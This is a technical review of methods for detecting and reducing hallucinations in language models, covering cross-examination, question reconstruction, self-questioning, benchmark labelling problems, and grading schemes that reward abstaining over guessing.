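LLaMA's results also raise doubts about the simpler checks as Cohen and colleagues ran them. On PopQA, 75.1% of LLaMA's claims were wrong, so a detector that rejected claims at random would have a precision of 75.1%. None of the four simpler checks did better. "Are you sure?" had a precision of 74.8%, and the other three did clearly worse, with about 67% for the two "I don't know" checks and 64.6% for the confidence threshold.

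The threshold's figures are the oddest, because they imply that it rejected about 221 of LLaMA's 249 correct answers but only 403 of its 751 wrong ones. If improbable answers were wrong more often than probable ones, as one would expect, even a badly placed threshold would reject a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. Either LLaMA's probabilities were very misleading on these questions or there was an error in the calculation.

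On PopQA, the tuned threshold scored an F1 of 64.9 for GPT-3, below the 71.9 from rejecting every claim. Tuning should have prevented this, because a threshold above every confidence score rejects every claim, and the search for the highest F1 could have chosen one. The training questions may have been easier than the test questions, which would have led tuning to select a lower threshold. Whatever the cause, the experiment probably understates how well token probabilities can detect errors.

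The comparison for LLaMA is also uneven because LLaMA, which had little training in following instructions, had to judge its own certainty in the simpler checks, while cross-examination also used ChatGPT. There was no control in which ChatGPT saw the claim and gave a verdict without first asking LLaMA any questions. If that worked nearly as well, ChatGPT's knowledge would explain the result, not the questioning. The same control would be useful for ChatGPT's own claims, because judging an unattributed sentence may be a different task from answering "Are you sure?", where admitting an error means retracting something the model has just asserted.

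These objections apply less to Cohen and colleagues' results for ChatGPT and GPT-3 on LAMA and TriviaQA. The same model was both examiner and examinee, a detector that rejected every answer scored no more than 41, and cross-examination beat the best simpler check by about 14 to 27 points even without a vote.

Cross-examination also beat simpler checks in a test outside the closed-book setting. Cohen and colleagues gave GPT-3 three Wikipedia passages with each question from Natural Questions, and its share of wrong answers fell from 49.9% to 33.6%. A detector of unchanged quality would normally lose F1 when errors become rarer, but cross-examination's F1 rose. Its precision increased from 79.3% to 87.5%, while its recall fell slightly, from 76.8% to 75.7%. The best simpler check, again the confidence threshold, had an F1 of 66.9, and rejecting every answer would have scored about 50.

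### F1 scores that do not add up

Several F1 scores in the main results don't match the precision and recall printed beside them. The largest gap is for "Are you sure?" with ChatGPT on PopQA, where the printed F1 is 63.9 but the harmonic mean of the precision (78.4%) and recall (35.7%) is 49.1.

The F1 of 63.9 printed for "Are you sure?" on ChatGPT's PopQA claims should be 49.1. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues scored the same verdicts by how well they recognise true claims. The check accepted 88.2% of the true claims, and 53.5% of the claims it accepted were true. These figures imply a precision of 78% and a recall of 36% for detecting false claims, which match the printed values and give the corrected F1. Someone may have copied 63.9 from the same appendix, where it is the "I don't know" score for recognising true PopQA claims. The May 2023 preprint has the same misprint. Correcting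 it makes "Are you sure?" look weaker but doesn't change the ranking of the checks.

A second mismatch, which is harder to resolve, affects the scores for ChatGPT's claims on Natural Questions. For a single examination, the printed F1 is 77.7, but the printed precision and recall give 74.7, the value in the table above. The appendix figures imply a precision of about 83% and a recall of about 77%, for an F1 near 80. They also imply higher scores on this dataset for the majority vote (about 84 instead of 79) and for "I don't know" (about 70 instead of 62). On ChatGPT's other three datasets, the appendix matches the printed precision and recall to within rounding. Cross-examination leads by a wide margin either way, but its Natural Questions scores for ChatGPT are uncertain by several points.

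The remaining mismatches are smaller, and none changes the ranking. The F1 calculated from precision and recall is 58.3 instead of 60.1 for GPT-3 with worked examples on TriviaQA, 77.2 instead of 76.7 for ChatGPT's single examinations on LAMA, and 81.2 instead of 80.3 for GPT-3 with the Wikipedia passages.

### What the follow-up questions add

An examination takes about ten model calls, but only three without the examiner's follow-up questions. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested a version that stopped after the first batch of questions. With GPT-3, they reported that F1 fell from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions and from 77.2 to 71.1 on TriviaQA, and they concluded that follow-up questions are important.

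The higher number in each of those pairs comes from a majority vote over three full examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5 on GPT-3's Natural Questions claims. If the shortened version was also a single run, removing the follow-ups lowered the score by 0.2 points, and the rest of the drop came from dropping the majority vote.

Neither the conference paper nor the preprint states whether the shortened version voted, but the description of the vote makes it very unlikely. The three examinations in a vote differ because the examiner samples its follow-up questions afresh each time. Without follow-up questions, nothing in that description would vary, and three runs would give the same verdict three times. The fair comparison is then between single runs:

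| Examinee | Version | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With follow-ups | 77.2 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| ChatGPT | Without | 75.1 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| GPT-3 | With follow-ups | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3 | Without | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| LLaMA | With follow-ups | 73.0 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 78.8 |
| LLaMA | Without | 72.0 | 74.6 | 70.7 | 77.1 |

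Follow-up questions helped in all 12 cases, so they probably have a real effect. But the gain was usually between half a point and two points, and it exceeded three points only for GPT-3 on PopQA. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT caught about 163 errors with follow-ups and 159 without, and rejected 34 true claims either way.

Follow-up questions also seem to have helped the two examiners in different ways. When GPT-3 examined its own claims, they raised precision on every dataset, by between two and five points, but lowered recall on three of the four. When ChatGPT was the examiner, the gain was mostly in recall. One possible but untested explanation is that the examiners had different set-up prompts. GPT-3's prompt told it to prove the claim wrong, so further questions may have given a true claim another chance to be accepted. ChatGPT's prompt told it to verify the claim, so more questions may have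 given it more chances to detect a problem.

Voting improved detection more than follow-up questions did. Going from one full examination to three raised F1 by three to ten points, depending on the model and dataset. Voting over three short examinations, each with a newly sampled first batch of questions, would take nine calls instead of about thirty. Cohen and colleagues did not try this, but their results suggest that it could keep much of the benefit.

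### Deliberately false claims

In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-3 to give wrong answers to the questions from all four datasets. Each model then cross-examined its own false claims, so the right verdict was always to reject. To make sure the claims were false, the researchers searched each one for the reference answer and its aliases, and also checked the claims by hand.

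With voting, ChatGPT rejected 87.1% of these claims on LAMA, 93.9% on PopQA, 94.2% on Natural Questions and 98.6% on TriviaQA. It caught between 76% and 84% of its own genuine errors. GPT-3 rejected between 75.8% and 98.5% of the claims with voting, but only 65.7% on LAMA with a single examination.

The test is easier than the real task because a model that gives a false answer on request can often give the correct one too. ChatGPT could answer more than three-quarters of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so follow-up questions would usually bring out the facts it had been told to avoid. When a model makes a genuine error, it usually has not stored the right answer or has failed to retrieve it, so its answers to follow-up questions may not contradict the error.

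Many of the claims are also absurd. One places Fontenay "in the beautiful country of Antarctica", and another makes J.K. Rowling the author of *The Jacket* because she wrote the Harry Potter books. An examiner could reject these without asking any questions. The set also contains no true claims, so it can't be used to measure false alarms, and a detector that rejected everything would score 100%.

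The set also contains questionable labels. It marks "Red Velvet is a type of cake" as false and "Red Velvet is a genre of music" as correct. The PopQA question was presumably about the genre of the South Korean pop group Red Velvet, but read on its own, the sentence about cake is true and the one about music is false. The examiner is given only the claim, so a correct verdict on either sentence would be counted as an error.

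### Which answers count as false

Precision and recall depend on which answers are labelled false. In the main experiment, Cohen and colleagues labelled a claim true whenever it contained the reference answer, even if other details in it were false. If the examiner rejects such a claim because of a false detail, such as a songwriter's nationality, the rejection counts as a false alarm, whereas overlooking the error counts as correct. The published precision may therefore be slightly too low, though nobody has measured by how much.

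Later researchers usually had too many answers to read, so they relied on automatic labels. *SINdex* (2025) tests a detector on several datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Its labelling rule converts the answer and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and labels the answer a hallucination unless their similarity score is above 0.95. A correct answer written as a full sentence could easily score lower and be mislabelled.

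Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how far such labels differ from human judgment. They used 300 questions, including 100 from TriviaQA. The rest came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, and a human annotator labelled all 900 answers.

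The annotator had to mark an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained any specific detail that was false. If the reference answer is "Paris", then "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination, although Cohen and colleagues' rule would count it as correct. True additional details did not count as hallucinations, and neither did "I am not sure".

Many automatic labels instead test faithfulness to the reference answer, counting any statement that the reference does not support as a hallucination. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore labeled a hallucination. Reference answers in trivia datasets are often a single name, so almost any full sentence adds something.

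Valjakka and colleagues asked seven language models to label the answers using two prompts, one that defined hallucination by faithfulness and one that defined it by factual correctness. They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For Mistral's TriviaQA answers, the labels from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had a kappa of 0.04 with the faithfulness prompt and 0.60 with the factual correctness prompt. For Llama's answers, the kappas were 0.45 and 0.81.

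A more capable judge did not solve the problem. Under the faithfulness prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers across the three datasets as hallucinations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did much better with the same prompt, apparently because it applied the instruction less literally. To test whether the additions caused these errors, Valjakka and colleagues removed them from the answers. The share of correct answers labelled as hallucinations under this prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

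Measures of word overlap also did poorly. ROUGE-L, a common one, scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference in the same order. A correct 30-word answer that contains all of a three-word reference scores only about 0.18 in the usual form of the measure. Valjakka and colleagues list detection papers from 2024 in which an answer had to score at least 0.3 or 0.5 to count as correct. On their own 900 answers, the cut-offs that best matched the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, and even with those, the kappa never reached 0.5. The answers in the older papers may have been shorter, in which case higher cut-offs make more sense.

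Such labels can badly distort a detector's score. Mistral gave 153 false answers out of 300, but GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels marked 297 as false. Against those labels, a detector that found exactly the 153 real errors would have a recall of 52% and an F1 of 68, while one that rejected every answer would have an F1 of 99.5. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 correct answers and missed 17 errors. Against these labels, the same perfect detector would have an F1 of about 83, roughly what ChatGPT's majority vote scored on TriviaQA in 2023.

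The human labels have limits too. One annotator supplied all the labels used for scoring. More than a quarter of the answers were cut off at a length limit, and the three models that wrote them were small. A second annotator independently labelled a third of the answers and disagreed with the first on nine of the 99 TriviaQA answers in that sample. By comparison, the follow-up questions in ChatGPT's examinations made a net difference of about four claims in 1,000.

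## Other ways to choose the follow-up questions

The examiner in *LM vs LM* can generate any question, and the examinee answers with its original claim in the prompt. Other methods choose questions by a fixed procedure, and some leave the original claim out of the prompt.

### Two forerunners from 2023

In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a request for politicians born in New York. The draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then writes a question about her birthplace, answers Chicago and removes her from the list.

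Dhuliawala and colleagues ran the method on LLaMA-65B in two ways, with the draft in view and with each check question in a separate prompt that hid it. This is close to comparing an examinee that can see its claim with one that cannot, which Cohen and colleagues did not do. On 55 requests for lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, 12% of the listed items were correct without checking, 15% with the draft in view and 22% with it hidden. The difference was smaller on 418 closed-book questions with short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when. The F1 of the answers (not of a detector) was 0.39 without checking, 0.46 with the draft in view and 0.48 with it hidden. Seeing the draft therefore seems to make the model repeat some errors, but on the short-answer questions, checking with the draft in view already gave most of the gain.

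The model still answers the check questions from the same memory it used for the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) names engineering as a field where this could lead the method to confirm a wrong answer.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, studied books and papers that language models make up. They had each of six models list 1,000 computer-science titles, and counted a title as invented if a Bing search found no match. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles. For a direct check, they asked the model ten times whether the title existed. For an indirect check, they asked it three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the title, and then had it estimate how much the author lists overlapped.

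For GPT-4, the best direct check had an AUROC of 0.887 and the indirect check had 0.878. For ChatGPT and Llama-2-70B, the indirect check was more accurate. The indirect check could fail when an invented title resembled a real one. For example, GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. All three times it was asked who wrote the book, it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

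### InterrogateLLM: from the answer back to the question

In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) use only one kind of follow-up question: what was the original question? One of their test questions is "What actors played in the 2009 movie Inglourious Basterds?" The prompt first gives the casts of a few other films, and the model then lists a cast for this one.

For the check, the researchers reverse the examples, so that each cast comes before its question, and put the model's new answer at the end. The model continues the pattern by writing a question to fit the cast. If it listed Brad Pitt, Diane Kruger and Christoph Waltz, it would probably write the original question again. If it listed the cast of another war film, it would probably write a question about that film instead.

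The model reconstructs the question five times. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, rises from 0.6 to 0.92 over the five attempts so that they differ more. An embedding model from OpenAI, ada002, then turns the original question and each reconstruction into vectors, and the detector averages their cosine similarities:

score = (1/K) × Σ (q · qₖ) / (‖q‖ ‖qₖ‖)

Here q is the vector of the original question, qₖ is the vector of the k-th reconstruction, and K is 5. A similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The detector rejects the answer if the average similarity is below 0.91. Suppose three reconstructions match the original question exactly and two name another film, each with a similarity of 0.80. The average would be 0.92, so the detector would accept the answer.

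Yehuda and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.91 because it best separated similar from dissimilar pairs of questions in a dataset from the website Quora. Their own questions follow fixed templates, so two questions about different films share most of their words. The Quora cut-off may be too lenient for these questions.

They tested GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama-2 on three datasets. Movies has 3,000 questions about casts, Books has 3,000 questions that ask for both the author and the year of publication, and the third dataset asks for the capitals of 181 countries. The table gives AUROC for four detectors. In the first, the examinee reconstructs the questions it answered. In the second, all three models reconstruct them. The third is SelfCheckGPT, which samples more answers to the same question and has GPT-3 judge whether they support the original answer. The fourth measures only the similarity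 between the question and the answer, without further calls to a language model.

| Examinee and dataset | Error share | Examinee reconstructs | Three models reconstruct | SelfCheckGPT | Question–answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Movies | 37% | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.709 |
| GPT-3, Books | 38% | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.530 |
| Llama-2-7B, Movies | 87% | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.770 |
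| Llama-2-7B, Books | 66% | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.641 |
| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 25% | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.950 |
| Llama-2-13B, Movies | 72% | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.728 |
| Llama-2-13B, Books | 58% | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 | 0.600 |
| Llama-2-13B, capitals | 60% | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.934 | 0.966 |

GPT-3 made no errors on the capitals dataset, so AUROC can't be calculated for it. For the Llama models, even the plain similarity between question and answer reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, so the dataset is a weak test of the more elaborate methods.

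On Movies and Books, an examinee working alone did slightly better than SelfCheckGPT in five of six cases and worse in one. Using three models gave a clearer advantage. Without the rising temperature, one reconstruction from each of the three models gave a higher AUROC on Movies than five from the examinee, whichever model was the examinee. Adding reconstructions from other models apparently helps more than adding them from the same one.

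Yehuda and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers accepted. The best result on Llama-2-7B's Movies answers was 81%, compared with the 50% that a detector would score by rejecting everything.

The error rates on Movies are probably too high. An answer counts as a hallucination if the names it shares with the reference make up less than 80% of all the distinct names across the two lists. One sample answer in the paper names 26 actors for *Jumanji*. Measured against that list, an answer that named only the 20 best-known ones would score 77% and count as a hallucination, even though every name was correct.

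A model can still reconstruct the original question from a wrong answer. Yehuda and colleagues saw this when the same model made the same error in answering the question and in reconstructing it. For example, a model that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia could easily reconstruct a question about Australia from "The capital is Sydney." One false detail in a long answer, such as one wrong actor in a film's cast list, is also hard to catch because the rest of the list still identifies the film.

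The opposite problem arises when a correct answer fits many questions. "Antarctica" is the right answer to the LAMA item about Bailey Peninsula, but nobody could work out from that word alone that the question was about the peninsula. The method suits answers that identify their question, such as a film's cast, but many answers in LAMA and PopQA do not. Yehuda and colleagues did not test either dataset.

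### Chain-of-Self-Questioning: checks before the answer

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) has the model question itself before answering. Şenol first prompts the model to list the information it would need, without answering yet. For the Natural Questions question about John Wilkes Booth's hair colour, the model might list who Booth was, whether photographs of him survive and what colour his hair was.

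A separate prompt for each item then asks which factual claim the model would rely on and how confident it is in that claim, from 0 to 100. Suppose it gives 99, 98 and 75. The program, not the model, decides from these numbers whether the model may answer. Şenol tested three rules, or gates, shown here with a threshold of 0.90 and with only the hair colour marked as critical:

| Version | Condition for answering | Outcome in the example |
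|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Average over all items is at least 0.90 | 0.91, so the model answers |
| Critical | Average over the critical items is at least 0.90 | 0.75, so it abstains |
| Adaptive | Average over all items is at least 0.90, average over critical items at least 0.65, and lowest critical item at least 0.40 | 0.91, 0.75 and 0.75, so the model answers |

If the question passes, a final prompt contains the accepted claims and requests the answer. Otherwise, the program records "I don't know". The adaptive version also checks whether the finished answer contradicts an accepted claim, and abstains if it does.

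The example shows a weakness of the grounded gate. The model's confidence was low on the only fact that mattered, but two easy items raised the average above the threshold. The critical gate avoids this, though it relies on the model to label the items well.

Şenol tested the method on 300 questions from Natural Questions with five models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5. The averages below are shares of all questions.

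| Method | Answered | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 100% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Grounded | 83.0% | 27.4% | 55.6% |
| Critical | 89.5% | 32.5% | 57.0% |
| Adaptive | 86.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% |

Compared with direct prompting, the grounded version gave about 13 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about four fewer right ones. If every answer it gave had matched the one from direct prompting, it would be equivalent to a detector with 76% precision and 32% recall, so about two-thirds of the errors would still reach the user.

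The trade-off was worse on TruthfulQA, where the models had to pick from a list of options. With the grounded gate, the share of wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% on average across 11 models, but 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the model got right when it had to choose after silent reasoning. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed the share of questions answered by less than one percentage point because the confidence scores were bunched together. Only raising it to 0.90 had much effect.

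The Natural Questions result is hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 did slightly worse under direct prompting than Llama 3 8B, a far smaller and older model. GPT-5.5 got 41.0% of the questions wrong and Llama 3 8B got 38.7% wrong. This suggests that many of the counted errors come from the marking or from outdated reference answers, not from what the models have stored. Some abstentions that look like avoided errors may therefore have withheld correct answers.

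The direct prompt also gave the models no chance to abstain. A fairer baseline would have been the same prompt with an "I don't know" option, which takes one call. Without it, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of listing the needed facts from the benefit of being allowed to abstain.

### Cross-Examiner: testing an explanation

*Cross-Examiner* takes its follow-up questions from the model's explanation. The system breaks the original question and the explanation into triples of subject, relation and object, much like the Wikidata facts behind LAMA. It then looks for triples that share a subject or object and writes a yes-or-no question about the link, with an expected reply.

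The paper's main example comes from BBQ, a dataset that tests models for social bias. In it, a Jewish person donates items for auction at a charity dinner and a Sikh person hands out flyers, and the question is who is giving. Google's Flan-UL2 explained that the Jewish person was giving items and the Sikh person was giving information, then chose the Sikh person.

The system looks for four patterns, in this order of priority:

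- **Path.** The question has the Jewish person donating items, and the explanation treats donating items as giving items. The follow-up asks whether the first implies the second, and the expected reply is yes.
- **Branch.** The Sikh person hands out flyers in the question and gives information in the explanation. The follow-up asks whether these are the same, and the expected reply is yes.
- **Explanation statement.** The follow-up turns one triple from the explanation into a question, "Is donating items giving?", and the expected reply is no.
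- **Question statement.** The follow-up puts the original question again about one of the people, here whether the Sikh person who handed out flyers was giving. The expected reply is yes.

The expected replies to the path question and the explanation question conflict. The explanation counts donating as giving, so a model that followed it would reply yes to both. The expected "no" matches only the final choice of the Sikh person. The system cannot detect a mismatch between an explanation and the final choice, and here that mismatch seems to have produced a faulty test.

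Eight annotators, all graduate students or researchers, rated the follow-up questions from 0 to 4, with three rating each question. A question got the top score if it was coherent English, could be answered yes or no, could expose a contradiction with the explanation, and came with the correct expected answer. The annotators agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.649, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

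The best version of the system used Llama 3.1 70B and wrote two questions for each explanation. At least two annotators gave the top score to 45.0% of them. The system failed on another 30.0%, producing no question or no expected reply. The best competing method skipped the triples and had the same model write three questions directly. It received the top score for 38.3% and failed on only 6.7%.

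A program can discard failures automatically. Among the remaining questions, 64% of those from the system with triples got the top score, compared with 41% of those from its simpler rival. But the test covered only 20 explanations, all by Flan-UL2, so the counts are small. Including failures, the system with triples produced 18 top-scoring questions out of 40, and the rival produced 23 out of 60. The rival therefore produced more top-scoring questions in total, but also many more poor ones.

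The annotators judged the questions rather than the verdicts, so the experiment doesn't measure precision or recall. The yes-or-no format may also make the questions less effective. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that open questions worked better than yes-or-no ones when the draft was hidden, and that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated.

Even a perfect version would measure consistency, not factual truth. In an example from the instructions to annotators, a model reads a story in which a woman likes to swim and concludes that she is a fish. When asked whether liking to swim implies that she is a fish, the model passes if it answers yes, which is consistent with its conclusion, and fails if it correctly answers no.

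### Number of calls and missed errors

Nobody has run these designs on the same questions. Yehuda and colleagues used SelfCheckGPT as their baseline, Şenol used prompts that required an answer, and *Cross-Examiner* used another way of writing questions. The scores therefore don't show how the designs rank against each other or against *LM vs LM*, but the designs differ in how many model calls they need and in which errors they are likely to miss. The table's call counts leave out the call that produces the original answer, except for Chain-of-Self-Questioning, where the answer comes last.

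| Method | Model calls | Original answer in view? | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LM vs LM* | About 10 | Yes, for both models | A false claim that the examinee defends without contradiction |
| Chain-of-Verification, draft hidden | 2, plus 1 per check question | Not while answering the checks | An error that returns when the model meets the fact on its own |
| InterrogateLLM | 5, or 15 with three models | Yes, but the question is hidden | A wrong answer that points to the right question, or one false detail in a long answer |
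| Chain-of-Self-Questioning, grounded | 2, plus 1 per item of information | No answer exists yet | A false claim held with high confidence |
| *Cross-Examiner*, two questions | About 6 | Yes, for the question writer | A false explanation that the model repeats |

Şenol counts three stages for the grounded version, but the confidence prompt runs once per item, so a question with five items takes seven calls.

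In the invented Australia example, a model that gives Sydney as the capital may reconstruct the question perfectly, report 95% confidence and consistently explain that the capital is the country's largest city. InterrogateLLM, Chain-of-Self-Questioning and *Cross-Examiner* would then all miss the error. A separate question about where Australia's parliament meets could still expose it, if the model has stored that fact and the person or program writing the questions includes that one.

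## Letting the model answer "I don't know"

Cohen and colleagues gave a model the option of replying "I don't know", but used that reply only to judge an answer the model had already given. If the model has this option from the start, its reply determines whether the user sees an answer at all. This avoids the need for an examiner, but it helps only if the model abstains on the questions it would get wrong and answers the others.

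Giving a model permission to abstain does not guarantee that it will abstain when it doesn't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

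### Why guessing pays on most tests

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that the error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

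Developers then train the model further, and could use this second stage to teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from doing so. They also argue this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", as in an exam that does not deduct marks for wrong answers. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01.

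Suppose models A and B have stored the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 40, while model B guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. B scores 64 to A's 60, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick B despite its 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

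### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence level t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering scores better than abstaining on average when this expected score is above 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t.

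With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 75%, the two choices have the same expected score. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that is the penalty for t = 2/3.) The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 9 for t = 0.9, and 0 for t = 0, which is the same as ordinary grading.

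A penalty of 3 would leave model A on 60 points and put model B on 64 − 108 = −44.

Several large exams have used penalties of this kind, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also built hallucination tests with penalties, but Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks, because developers compete on those. They also want each test to state its penalty, so that one model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting when it abstains. If the penalty is unstated, a model that often guesses does best when the penalty is small, and one that often abstains does best when it is large.

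### Objections to the rule

The rule requires the model to estimate its own chance of being right. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, its confidence implies a gain of 0.6 points per question, but it will lose an average of 0.6. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and matched it less closely afterwards. An overconfident model would lose points under the new rule, which gives developers a reason to correct the overconfidence but not a method for doing so.

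Overconfidence has causes other than grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes it partly to right-or-wrong grading, but adds that training on human ratings can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct, and that fine-tuning often sharpens a model's probabilities, making it look more certain. Kalai and colleagues accept that there are several causes, but argue that even a perfect method for training honest models would look bad on the leaderboards while the tests reward guessing. If they are right, better grading is necessary but may not be enough.

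OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain. This is a response to some researchers' view that hallucinations are inevitable and that no grading scheme can therefore help. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of little use for other questions. The practical issue is how many right answers a model gives up for each wrong one it avoids.

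There is also no obviously correct value of t, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues reply that even an arbitrary value allows objective grading, as long as the instructions include it.

### I-CALM: stating the rewards in the prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stating rewards in the prompt changes the behaviour of an already trained model. The points appeared only in the prompt, and the model received no further training.

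In the prompt, a correct answer is worth 1 point, "I don't know" is worth 0.4 and an incorrect answer is worth −1. The model must also give a confidence score between 0 and 1. A separate instruction lists five principles: tell the truth, treat topics with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for one's words, and honour reason and clarity. If the model replies "I don't know", it must include its best guess and a confidence score for that guess in the same response. The user would not see the guess, but researchers can use it to check whether the model was right to abstain.

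These rewards fit the rule from Kalai and colleagues. The expected value of answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 0.7. The prompt therefore implies a threshold of 70% without stating it.

In their main test, Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini (with minimal reasoning), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B each of PopQA's 14,267 questions once. They compared I-CALM with a plain question and with a prompt that allowed "I don't know" but didn't mention points, confidence or principles. The table converts their results into answers per 1,000 questions.

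| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 453 | 517 | 30 | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" allowed | 226 | 64 | 710 | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 36% |
| Gemini, plain question | 555 | 444 | 1 | 44% |
| Gemini, "I don't know" allowed | 475 | 229 | 296 | 33% |
| Gemini, I-CALM | 479 | 227 | 294 | 32% |
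| Llama, plain question | 305 | 658 | 37 | 68% |
| Llama, "I don't know" allowed | 2 | 0 | 998 | 12% |
| Llama, I-CALM | 217 | 230 | 553 | 52% |

Compared with the plain question, I-CALM removed 317 wrong answers and 89 right ones per 1,000 questions for GPT-5 mini, and 428 wrong answers and 88 right ones for Llama. Simply permitting the models to abstain affected the three very differently. Llama stopped answering almost entirely and GPT-5 mini withheld half of the answers it could have got right, so I-CALM's main benefit for these two was preventing excessive abstention.

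For Gemini, the longer prompt made almost no difference to what a user would see. Zong and colleagues still report better abstention with I-CALM, because their score is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, and it counts the hidden guesses Gemini made after abstaining. Gemini's score improved from 0.31 to 0.38, but its hidden guesses were also worse under I-CALM. Counting answers and guesses together, it got about 545 questions per 1,000 right, compared with 568 under the simpler prompt. Worse guesses raise this score even if the user receives the same answers.

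Each abstention can also count as a rejection of the hidden guess. By that standard, I-CALM gives GPT-5 mini a precision of about 80% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of about 71. Rejecting every answer and guess would give the same F1, because 55% of them were wrong.

I-CALM also scores lower under its own points system than a program that always replies "I don't know", which would earn 400 points per 1,000 questions. GPT-5 mini would earn 364 − 200 + 0.4 × 436, or about 338, while Gemini and Llama would earn about 370 and 208. GPT-5 mini would have earned about 446 with the simpler prompt, which doesn't mention points.

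### How far models respond to the stated stakes

A model that followed the rewards would abstain more as the reward for abstaining rose. Zong and colleagues raised this reward in steps from 0.2 to 0.8, which moved the break-even confidence from 60% to 90%. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini answered 59%, 56%, 59% and 61% of the questions, so it answered slightly more at the highest reward than at the lowest.

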